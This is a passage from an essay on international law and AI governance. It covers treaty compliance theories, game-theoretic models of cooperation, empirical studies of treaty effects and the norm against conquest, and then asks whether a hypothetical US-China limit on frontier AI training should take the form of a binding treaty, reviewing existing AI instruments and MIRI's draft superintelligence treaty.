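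Waldron finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of Hart's work. Hart had argued against earlier theorists that a rule can bind without a court to punish those who break it, and he called the rule of recognition law even though it imposes no duty that a court enforces. By that reasoning, the rule on royal assent also has a good claim to be called law. If a monarch ever refused assent, the courts might start to recognise bills passed without it, so the rule could affect what counts as law.

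A written constitution reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it. The US Constitution doesn't mention political parties or require presidential electors to vote for the candidate their state's voters chose, although Americans expect them to. It guarantees every state a republican form of government, but courts have refused to enforce the guarantee. Waldron thinks that there may be no sharp line between law and the customs of people in power at the foundations of a legal system, and that legal theorists should stop insisting on one. He does not conclude that constitutional rules aren't law.

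Treaties and constitutions both ultimately depend on acceptance. But in a stable country, officials make and apply a great deal of other law under the constitution, and they would put all of that law at risk if they abandoned the constitution.

A.V. Dicey, a Victorian constitutional lawyer whom Waldron discusses, explained how ordinary law can protect a constitution. By convention, Parliament had to meet every year. If ministers failed to summon it, no court could order them to. But the annual statute that authorised army discipline would expire, and much of the country's taxation would become unlawful. Officials who carried on as usual would soon face lawsuits and prosecutions, so ministers could break the convention only if hundreds of other people were willing to break the law. Dicey's critics reply that this protects at most a few conventions, and would not obviously protect the convention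 on royal assent.

### Objections to the comparison

Talk of "the state" can obscure the fact that a government consists of many people. As Dicey's example suggests, a constitution can enable some of them to check others. A judge can threaten an official with contempt, a legislature can refuse money, and a soldier can decline an unlawful order. B has no such influence over A's officials. It might gain some if A wrote the limit on training into its own law, so that engineers and ministers who broke it risked prosecution at home. Until then, a treaty has far less support from ordinary law than a constitution can have.

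Constitutional courts also have more authority than international ones. The Supreme Court heads a hierarchy of courts that follow its precedents. People can sue officials without the president's consent, while the International Court of Justice needs the consent of both governments to hear a dispute. Goldsmith and Levinson acknowledge that constitutional courts have reduced uncertainty to a "remarkable" but limited extent. In the dispute between A and B, this difference would matter more than most of the similarities. A court with the Supreme Court's standing could at least settle whether the limit covers military laboratories, even if A then ignored the ruling.

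Patterson (2010), in *Rethinking "International Law"*, a review on the legal website Jotwell, agrees that anyone who questions whether international law works must ask the same about constitutional law. But he objects that game theory, the study of how people choose when the outcome depends on one another's choices, can at most explain why states comply, and can't show that the rules are law. Two gangs might keep out of each other's territory for years because each fears retaliation, but nobody would infer that they had a legal boundary. The objection is correct, but it does little to weaken the article, which disclaims any theory of law. It does mean that defenders of treaties can't treat the article as proof that treaties are law.

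Levinson expanded the comparison into a book, *Law for Leviathan* (2024). He argues that constitutional lawyers have fallen behind international lawyers, who had to think about how law can govern a state because sceptics kept asking. In his view, Hobbes was wrong that nobody can impose law on a sovereign state, but right that such law would have to differ in kind from the law states impose on ordinary people. The book also gives more attention to why states need limits. A state needs power to protect its people, but it can use that power to harm them, and making it too weak to do harm may also make it useless.

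Hakimi (2025) reviews the book in *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost* and argues that Levinson gives up Hobbes's definition of law but keeps his idea of what law is for. Levinson holds that law fails if its subjects can ignore it or decide for themselves what it is. By this standard, law for states will nearly always look inferior, because no single authority settles its meaning and no superior force secures obedience. Hakimi thinks the standard confuses authority with coercion. She defines authority as a socially recognised entitlement to decide how to govern, and says that it works by empowering people. She notes that even in an ordinary court, the judge who decides the case isn't the one who uses force on the loser.

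That last observation shows that domestic law also depends on one set of officials acting on the decisions of another. Her wider argument suits some treaties better than others. A treaty that sets up a body to manage a shared river may succeed by giving people the authority to decide things together. A and B, however, made their pact to prevent a particular act. If A carries out the training run anyway, B's standing to complain under the pact will do little to make up for it.

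A sceptic can also accept the comparison and conclude that neither constitutions nor treaties are law. Anyone who defends treaties by comparing them to constitutions therefore needs a separate reason to believe that constitutions are law.

The best reason to count constitutional limits as law is probably that the alternative is hard to accept. If a rule needs a higher enforcer to be law, then a president who stayed in office after his second term would break custom but not the law, and courts that called it illegal would be mistaken. Most people are more confident that this is false than they are in any theory of sovereignty, so they can reasonably give up the theory. But then they can't deny that the pact is law merely because nobody stands above A and B, though they may still doubt that A will keep it.

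## Whether treaties change what states do

Whether A will keep the limit depends partly on why states keep treaties. International lawyers often quote the American scholar Louis Henkin, who wrote that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" almost all of the time. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out that people repeat this without evidence, and that evidence would be hard to collect. Anyone scoring Iraq's record, for example, would have to weigh its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Chayes and Chayes think nobody can prove the opposite claim either, that states break treaties whenever it suits them.

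Even perfect compliance would not show that a treaty was effective. The members of the international whaling convention kept to its quotas, but the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high. Judging a treaty's effectiveness requires comparing what states did under it with what they would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Theories of international relations differ mainly in what they assume states would have done.

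### Interests, institutions and ideas

Realists expect states to behave much the same with a treaty as without one. Hans Morgenthau, the best-known realist of the twentieth century, wrote that states "will keep their bargains as long as it is in their interest". As Goldsmith and Levinson describe the usual charge against international law, states are bound only by rules they accept, so the rules tend to suit the powerful, who interpret away or ignore any that don't.

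Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner developed this view more carefully in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They sorted the behaviour that lawyers credit to international law into four patterns. In "coincidence of interest", each state does what it would do whatever the others did. Two neighbours may never cross a desert border, for example, because neither wants anything on the other side. In coercion, a strong state makes a weak one comply. In coordination, each state wants to do what the others do, as when they divide up radio frequencies. In cooperation, each state would like to cheat but doesn't, because cheating would end a relationship that benefits it. A treaty adds nothing to the first pattern, but it can help with coordination and cooperation by setting out what the parties expect of one another.

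Institutionalists also assume that states are self-interested, but they are more hopeful about cooperation. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international institutions can make promises worth keeping by providing information about who is cheating, making new agreements easier to reach, and making a state's conduct under one agreement affect its reputation when it negotiates the next. An institutionalist can therefore agree with Morgenthau that states act on their interests and still say that a treaty changed what a state did by changing what was in its interest.

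Constructivists doubt that interests come first; they think rules and arguments help shape what a state wants and even what it regards as normal for a state to do. The political scientist Martha Finnemore studied the old practice of sending warships to collect debts from foreign governments. A Hague convention of 1907 banned the practice unless the debtor refused arbitration or ignored the award. Brazeal's *Law, War, and Four Modes of Conflict* cites her claim that European states then stopped doing it. They were still strong enough to collect debts by force, but on a constructivist reading, they no longer saw it as a respectable way to deal with a debtor.

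Chayes and Chayes describe how making a treaty can change a state's interests. Before the ozone layer negotiations of the 1980s, the American position had to pass through more than half a dozen departments and agencies, each with its own view of what the country needed. Governments then argued with each other over similar questions for years. In the process, officials often discovered or revised their country's interests, and some would have to run the treaty they had written. Afterwards, an official who proposed to break the rule had to persuade colleagues who were used to following it.

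Chayes and Chayes also give a Cold War example. Without the treaty limiting anti-missile defences, the Soviet Union could have built such a system legally, and the United States would probably have responded with its own system or some other limited move. Building it in violation of the treaty would have provoked broad hostility and damaged relations for years. A constructivist will attribute the stronger reaction to outrage at a broken promise. A realist can reply that a state which expects outrage has an interest in avoiding it. Chayes and Chayes complain that once realists count reputation as an interest, their theory loses much of its power, because almost any act of compliance will then fit it.

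### When a promise can enforce itself

Game theorists have worked out when self-interest alone is enough to make states keep a promise. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if both comply than if both cheat. Suppose two states have agreed to cut tariffs and receive these payoffs each year.

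| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A cheats** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If they play once, both cheat and each get a payoff of 1. This is Hobbes's problem of the man who has to perform first. If they expect to play again, each can threaten to cheat forever after any violation, which game theorists call the grim strategy.

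The result depends on four quantities. T, the temptation, is what a state gets in the year it cheats while the other complies. R, the reward, is what each gets when both comply. P, the punishment, is what each gets when both cheat. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff next year is worth to a state as a fraction of the same payoff now. A government that may lose office soon, or that expects the relationship to end, has a low δ.

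A state that always complies receives R every year, and the total value of that stream today is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A state that cheats receives T once and P ever after, which is worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Complying pays at least as well when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

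The numerator, T − R, is what a state gains in the year it cheats. The denominator, T − P, is the difference between its payoff that year and its payoff in each punishment year that follows. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At a discount factor of exactly 0.5, complying and cheating are both worth 6. At 0.9, complying is worth 30 and cheating only 14, so an agreement between two patient states can hold without a sovereign to enforce it.

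The formula applies only if the other side notices a violation at once. If the violation stays hidden for k years, the cheating state receives T in each of those years, and cooperation holds only if δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the same payoffs and four years of concealment, the threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.84. Inspection can therefore support a treaty without adding a penalty, by shortening the time in which a state benefits from cheating.

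Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two states that expect each other to cheat will both go on cheating, however patient they are. A treaty may help them settle on cooperation instead by marking which acts count as violations. The grim strategy also hurts the state that uses it, because that state gives up R too. After a violation, both governments would usually rather resume cooperating, and a state that expects this has less reason not to cheat.

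### Good compliance or easy promises

Chayes and Chayes think this model focuses on the wrong thing. Sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful value, so states seldom use them, yet treaties mostly seem to work. Chayes and Chayes attribute most violations to ambiguous text, a government's lack of money or staff to carry out its promise, or social and economic changes it can't control, rather than to calculation. They think punishing a state for such a violation would be pointless. They would rather clarify the obligation, offer technical and financial help, and make every state's conduct visible, and they ask only for an acceptable overall level of compliance. Political scientists call this the managerial school.

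Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high and enforcement is rare, but draw a different conclusion. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a better-funded district, and hears few wrong notes in either. She doesn't notice that her own orchestras have switched to easier music. States also choose how demanding their agreements are, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to violate.

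Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their model, two states begin with tariffs of 100 percent and a discount factor of 0.95. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to support a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent. A shallow treaty therefore needs hardly any enforcement, and a good record of compliance with it is little evidence that states would comply with a deeper one.

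In this model, the penalty must be at least as large as the violator's gain from cheating, regardless of the victim's loss. The law of countermeasures instead requires a response commensurate with the injury suffered. If a state gains far more from a violation than the other party loses, the lawful response may be too small to deter the violation.

Downs and colleagues looked for deep agreements that had worked without enforcement and found few. The first Soviet-American agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels and let both sides add missiles at sea. The second, in 1979, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Later treaties did much more, including one that cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, but the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so nobody can say how many of those weapons it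 would have kept without a treaty. Most of the reductions in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Two economists they cite thought the treaty codified cuts that polluters were already willing to make. That may also help explain why it is hard to find cases where the protocol's trade penalties were used.

Trade commitments deepened over several decades, and enforcement grew with them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization, authorised retaliation only once, because the accused state could veto it. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in the 1990s, they removed the veto. Downs and colleagues believe the cuts would have been impossible without that change. If so, the long blockade on appointing the organisation's appeal judges should make deep trade commitments harder to keep.

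They also dispute that violations are mostly innocent. The Washington Naval Treaty, in force from 1923, limited the size of warships. It allowed converted aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were both closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by a fifth. The treaty left some terms vague, such as "naval base", but that doesn't explain why navies understated the size of their ships, and the great naval powers did not need technical assistance to comply.

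The managerial school can fairly reply that judging a treaty's depth requires guessing what states would have done without it, and that a critic who assumes every successful treaty was shallow is no longer testing the claim. Chayes and Chayes also point out that a loose first agreement may lead to more serious efforts, as the history of the trade regime suggests. But Downs and colleagues have shown why a high rate of compliance can't settle whether treaties change what states do: compliance will look better when the promises are easier to keep.

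### Which states make the promise

Governments also choose which treaties to join, which creates what statisticians call a selection effect. Suppose ten countries with plentiful foreign currency promise never to block payments abroad, and ten that regularly run short make no such promise. The ten that promised will have a perfect record and the others a poor one, even if the promise influenced nobody.

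Two political scientists disagreed over a real case of this kind, Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, which forbids members to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade or to run several exchange rates at once. A country can join the Fund without accepting these duties straight away, so researchers can compare members that have accepted them with members that haven't. Beth Simmons made this comparison in 2000 and found that states that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to impose restrictions, even after she allowed for differences in their economies. She concluded that the legal commitment helped hold them to their policies.

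Jana von Stein replied in 2005 with "Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?" The Fund's staff encouraged governments to accept Article VIII once they were already able to comply, so acceptance might only identify the states that would have complied anyway. Simmons had controlled for conditions she could measure. Von Stein used a statistical model meant to account for unmeasured ones as well, such as a government's determination to keep its markets open. In her results, most of the apparent effect of the commitment disappeared.

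Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in the same year that a treaty can attract states already inclined to comply and still make them comply more. They criticised von Stein's model for relying on strong assumptions about unobserved factors. Using a different method, matching, they compared states that had accepted the duties with similar states that hadn't, and again found that the commitment constrained behaviour. Matching has its own weakness, because two governments can look alike in the data but differ in their intentions. The exchange left the size of the effect uncertain, because estimates depend heavily on what a researcher assumes about those intentions.

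The same difficulty affects research on courts. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, governments can declare in advance which tribunal they prefer for maritime disputes. *Causal Inference International Law and Maritime Disputes* argues that governments are unlikely to make these declarations at random, so comparing those that make them with those that don't may mislead. A declaration may also affect states differently, in which case even a sound estimate for those that made one would be a poor guide to the rest.

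Selection can also make treaties look less effective than they are. A government that abuses its citizens may sign a human rights convention to deflect criticism, and if many do, the convention will look useless or even harmful, even if it helps elsewhere.

### What 224 studies found

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the largest attempt to combine the evidence, a study they published with colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. The team searched eleven databases, reviewed 24,096 records and kept 224 quantitative studies of the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Because the studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which expresses how far an estimate lies from zero relative to its uncertainty, and then pooled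 the results.

Treaties on trade and finance had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any treaty, including an association with more child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which isn't about children, was associated with less child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments signed human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring them.

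Outside trade and finance, the team compared four treaty features. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no detectable difference, but treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were more effective. The team's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included comparisons by subject and by type of enforcement before the team saw the data. The finding supports Downs against the managerial school, whose preferred remedy is transparency.

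Comparing treaties with and without sanctions doesn't prove that adding a sanctions clause would rescue a weak treaty. Governments that mean to keep an agreement may be more willing to accept penalties for breaking it, in which case the clause would be as much a sign of their seriousness as a cause of the treaty's success. The comparison could also understate how much penalties help, if negotiators add them mainly where cheating is most tempting.

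Poirier answered the title question of Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* with "Not really", but the figures support a narrower conclusion. A Z-statistic measures how confidently researchers can distinguish an effect from zero, not how large or valuable the effect is. An average near zero can also mean that some treaties worked while others backfired. Nobody has evaluated most of the world's more than 250,000 treaties in this way, so some that seem to fail may only lack good studies. Economists have disagreed even about the trade result. Andrew Rose reported in 2004 that membership of the world trade system made little difference to how much countries traded. Three years later, Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei found that it made a large difference, but mainly for rich countries.

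Studies that measured a treaty's influence from the date of signature found the largest effects. Hoffman reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies measuring from ratification found much smaller effects, and those measuring from entry into force found none. Yet a treaty normally binds a state only once it enters into force. Hoffman and Poirier infer that treaties work more through the social pressure of negotiating and signing than through legal obligation.

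There are other explanations. A government that expects to be bound will often change its laws before it ratifies, so the legal duty could be the cause even though the change came first. The change could also have been under way before anyone signed, as with the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The timing does count against the view that states begin to behave differently on the day a treaty becomes law, which few lawyers would defend.

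### The treaty that outlawed war

None of these methods works well on the most important rule in international law, the ban on conquest, because nearly every state is subject to it, which leaves too few others to compare them with. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The Second World War began eleven years later, and historians have generally treated the pact as wishful thinking. Hathaway and Shapiro argued in *The Internationalists* (2017) that it was among the most transformative events in history.

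Before 1928, as they describe it, international law let a state go to war to right an alleged wrong and keep whatever territory it won. In the 1840s President James Polk justified the American war against Mexico partly as a way to collect unpaid debts. Neutral states couldn't impose economic sanctions on an aggressor, because neutrality required them to treat both sides alike. The pact made aggressive war illegal, so lawyers had to rethink the rules on conquest and neutrality. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, the United States announced that it would not recognise conquests, and the League of Nations took the same position.

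With a team of students, Hathaway and Shapiro compiled 254 territorial changes that involved military conflict between 1816 and 2014. From 1816 to 1928, the average state had a 1.33 percent chance of being conquered in any year, or about once in a human lifetime. The risk rose slightly over the next two decades, to 1.8 percent, and after 1948 it fell, by their count, to about once or twice in a thousand years. Because the risk rose at first, they base their argument on what happened to the conquests made between 1928 and 1948. Most states refused to recognise them, and all the unrecognised ones except Taiwan were eventually reversed.

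Brazeal, a legal scholar and army lawyer, thinks the outcome of the war explains this better. Germany, Italy and Japan made nearly all the conquests between 1928 and 1945, and the winners of a war do not usually let the losers keep what they took. He looks for cases where the two explanations predict different outcomes. If the pact mattered, the Allies should have given up their own illegal gains, and the Axis powers should have kept land they had conquered lawfully before 1928.

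On the whole, neither happened. The Soviet Union took the Baltic states in 1940 and held them until 1991. After the war it acquired territory from Germany, Poland, Japan, Romania and Finland, and France took a small piece of Italy. Italy lost Libya and Japan lost Korea, though they had conquered both before the pact. Britain and France even recognised Italy's conquest of Ethiopia, which was reversed only after Italy had fought them and lost.

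Brazeal also argues that the change began earlier and that other causes completed it. The debt-collection convention dates from 1907, and the League's founding treaty already restricted war. Scholars have proposed nuclear weapons, democracy, trade and international organisations as causes of the decline in conquest after 1948. Even among legal explanations, the United Nations Charter is a more natural candidate than the 1928 pact. Brazeal finds almost no sign that the officials who redrew the map after the war cared whether a conquest had happened before or after 1928, and he thinks the book's thorough research team would have found such evidence if it existed.

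His objections are strong against the claim that this particular pact was the turning point, but weaker against the idea that a legal norm against conquest had some effect. Either side can cite the Baltic states. The Soviet Union held them by force for half a century and lost them because it collapsed. But the United States had refused to recognise the annexation throughout, and in 1991 the three countries presented themselves as old states recovering their independence, a claim other governments readily accepted.

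### Reading the wars of 2022 to 2026

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and in September claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions. Two weeks later the UN General Assembly declared the annexations invalid by 143 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Many governments imposed sanctions, sent Ukraine weapons, and froze Russian state assets.

A believer in the rule will say this is how it works. Under nineteenth-century law, as Hathaway and Shapiro describe it, other states would have waited to see who won and then accepted the new border, and any that imposed sanctions would have broken the law. Vladimir Putin also claimed self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state confirms a rule when it excuses its conduct by appealing to an exception.

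Realists emphasize that a nuclear power took what land it could and that condemnation did not make it withdraw. Several of the largest countries that abstained, including China and India, kept buying Russian oil. On this view, the long decline of conquest depended on a balance of power, and conquest returned when a strong state judged it could get away with it.

The United States, which had done more than any other country to build the postwar rules, joined Israel in bombing Iran in June 2025, and in January 2026 its forces attacked Venezuela and seized the president, Nicolás Maduro. Neither operation annexed territory, and Hathaway and Shapiro's figures leave out such interventions, including the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, so the attacks don't directly contradict their claim about conquest. But the charter bans force between states in general, and the norm against taking territory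 may not survive for long if powerful governments disregard the rest of that ban. Hathaway and Shapiro had already warned in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that the norm against force was collapsing, partly because of President Trump's threats to take Greenland and the Panama Canal.

That warning is at least consistent with their theory. If law helped to limit conquest, conquest should return as states stop treating the law as binding. Realists also expect it to return, for a different reason. Power and respect for law are shifting at the same time, so events so far fit both accounts. The fate of the Ukrainian territories may be a better test. Brazeal's explanation of the 1940s implies that an undefeated conqueror keeps its gains. If Russia gave the land up without losing the war, because holding unrecognised territory was too great a burden, that would be hard to explain by force alone. If most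 governments formally recognised the annexations, that would be strong evidence against the theory that law restrains conquest.

### How far effects bear on law

Even if most treaties outside trade change very little, they could still be law, just as a speed limit is still law when drivers ignore it. Hart's test is whether states treat a rule as a standard, and trade figures and death tolls are poor evidence of that. Governments' justifications for their actions are better evidence, even if they are lies, because a government chooses excuses it expects others to accept.

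Still, how states behave has some bearing on whether international law is law. Kelsen held that a legal order exists only if people by and large follow it, and Hart likewise thought that a legal system needs general obedience from its subjects. So evidence that states ignored all international rules would count against international law as a whole. The existing evidence doesn't come close to showing that. Trade treaties mostly do what their makers intended, and even the studies that find no effect from other treaties don't find general disobedience, since a state can comply with a treaty without changing its behaviour.

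A treaty's success doesn't show that it is law either, since two gangs can also keep a bargain for years. To judge whether the limit on training will hold, B should ask how much A could gain by cheating, how soon anyone would notice, and what A would lose afterwards. The limit's legal status matters here only as far as it changes one of those answers, for instance by making a violation easier to recognise or by bringing other states in against the violator.

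## Whether an agreement on frontier AI should be legally binding

Suppose states A and B have agreed how large a training run they will allow and how each will check on the other. They can put these terms in a treaty, or in a joint statement that creates no legal obligation. Since nobody could force either state to comply even with a treaty, A's president might reasonably ask why anyone should bother to ratify one.

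A treaty gives a state more ways to respond to a breach than a political promise does. If state A breaks a political promise, state B may respond with unfriendly acts that were already legal, such as cancelling a summit or refusing visas, which lawyers call retorsion. B may not suspend airline routes or tariff cuts that it owes A under other treaties, because countermeasures are lawful only in response to a breach of a legal obligation. The extra options matter for a limit on AI training, because if B responded in kind by exceeding the limit itself, the race would restart. They matter less for chip sales, which may be B's strongest leverage, because B can stop them whether or not the agreement is binding, unless another agreement requires them.

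A treaty also still binds a state after its government changes. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme, and the State Department described the deal as a set of political commitments. President Trump left it in May 2018 simply by announcing his decision. When he left a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles the next year, he had to give six months' notice. Neither agreement survived, but six months' warning would help B a good deal if A were about to resume large training runs.

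A government often needs new legislation before it can ratify a binding treaty, and its courts can then enforce that legislation against the country's companies and engineers. Ministers could propose the same law after a non-binding joint statement, but they would have a weaker argument for it.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Agreements differ in more than whether they are legally binding. Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed measuring them on three dimensions. Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds the states that make it. Precision is how clearly the rules define what states must, may or may not do. Delegation is how much authority states give to third parties to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules. Each is a matter of degree, and an agreement can score high on one and low on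 the others.

The Iran deal imposed little legal obligation, but its terms were precise. It capped uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent and the stockpile at 300 kilograms, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked both. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer was a binding treaty, but it required little more than research, cooperation and "appropriate measures". It was therefore much easier to tell whether Iran was keeping its promise than whether a party to the ozone convention was.

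### Hard law and soft law

Hard law, unlike soft law, creates legally binding obligations. The usual argument for it is that a promise is better evidence of a government's intentions if it was hard to make. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and proponents argue that a president who meant to cheat would be unlikely to spend months winning those votes. He might do so, however, if the treaty would slow his rival down in the meantime. Presidents can also make agreements that bind the country under international law without such a vote, and these are weaker evidence of commitment.

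Ratification can also fail. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. The United States had stopped its nuclear test explosions in 1992 and did not resume them in the 25 years after the vote, so it kept to the treaty's main term without ratifying it.

Kal Raustiala (2005) pointed out in *Form and Substance in International Agreements* that governments choose an agreement's legal form together with its content, and those that accept a binding form may protect themselves by promising less or by weakening the review of their conduct. B could then end up with a treaty that A fully complies with because it requires A to do almost nothing.

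Soft law is quicker to adopt and revise than a treaty. Leaders can agree on a joint statement at one meeting and change it at the next. Officials who suspect they have misjudged a technology may also promise more if they can correct their mistakes. But a treaty can allow for change too. Under the Montreal Protocol, a qualified majority of the parties can speed up cuts to chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every party without a new ratification.

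Soft law also attracts more signatures. This helps more with a problem like climate change, which has emitters everywhere, than with frontier AI, which two countries dominate. Countries without large data centres add little to a training limit at first, although they may matter later as suppliers of chips or as places where a forbidden project could move.

Research on existing treaties gives some support to each side. In the studies that Poirier and Hoffman pooled, signing a treaty seemed to matter more than becoming legally bound by it. But treaties with enforcement mechanisms did better than those without, which favors a binding agreement, since a sanctions clause makes little sense in a document that nobody is obliged to follow.

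### What governments have agreed so far

Among the main international AI instruments, only the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is a treaty. It opened for signature in September 2024 and takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. The United States, Britain and the European Union all signed on the first day, but signing alone does not bind them to its terms. China did not take part in the negotiations.

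The convention illustrates Raustiala's point. It covers the effects of AI on human rights and democratic institutions, and it excludes national defence altogether. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each state chooses whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or to take other suitable measures. The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them might interfere with human rights or democracy. A's secret training run would fall outside the convention on at least two of these grounds, even if A had ratified it.

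The New Delhi Declaration came out of an international AI summit in February 2026. More than eighty countries endorsed it, including the United States and China. It sets out general aims, such as secure and trustworthy AI, and lists voluntary initiatives. A government that ignored it would not breach any legal obligation.

The United Nations has created institutions for AI but has not made rules for it. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of forty experts, who assess evidence about AI without prescribing policy, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others exchange views. Both cover only non-military uses. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against the panel's membership. The panel could still help a later treaty, because governments that agree on the dangers have one less dispute to settle.

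### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The closest arrangement to the imagined pact is the one Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Washington in September 2026. The White House, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a separate communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two steps from the Chinese side.

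Neither announcement, as reported, defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. The two governments also use different names for the subject. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, but Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, continued to use "artificial intelligence".

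An informal document can still be a treaty. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one. But the court had a signed text recording what the governments had accepted. The United States and China issued separate statements on the AI channel, according to *China and the U.S. agree* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. During the same visit, they did agree to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. Unless an unpublished text exists, the AI channel is soft law.

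It is also less specific than its Cold War predecessors. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a binding agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They delegated nothing to a third party, and nobody could have forced the Soviet Union to give notice, but each state knew what sort of event it had promised to report.

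The United States and China held a dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They had planned another round for November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would move the dialogue forward.

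Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

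It is hard to tell how much the pledge covers. Bessent first spoke of any military decision and then, in the same interview, of major military operations, a much smaller class. A week later, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The pledge is wider but vaguer than the November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

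It is unclear whether officials held the separate November session. On 24 November, a picture caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. The essay, by Gilad Abiri, proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government appears to have published results from such a session by early December, so the pledge on military decisions is the only reported product of the month's AI diplomacy. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

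| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | High for states that ratify, once it is in force | Low | Low; the parties review one another's reports |
| New Delhi Declaration | None in law | Low | None |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | No duties on how states develop AI | Low | The panel assesses evidence but makes no rules |
| US-China incident channel | Political only | Low | None |

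None of these instruments limits the training of a frontier model. They are also all imprecise, so making the non-binding ones binding would change little. It would still be unclear what the United States had to report to China, or when.

### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until it can be done safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. They argue that developers are not on course to control such systems and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable.

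The first parties would be the United States and China, with other states joining later. The table below condenses MIRI's *Summary* of the draft's fifteen articles.

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| I | States may not develop or deploy superintelligence, or allow it on their territory |
| II | Definitions, including the compute thresholds |
| III | An Executive Council to govern the agreement and a Coalition Technical Body to run it |
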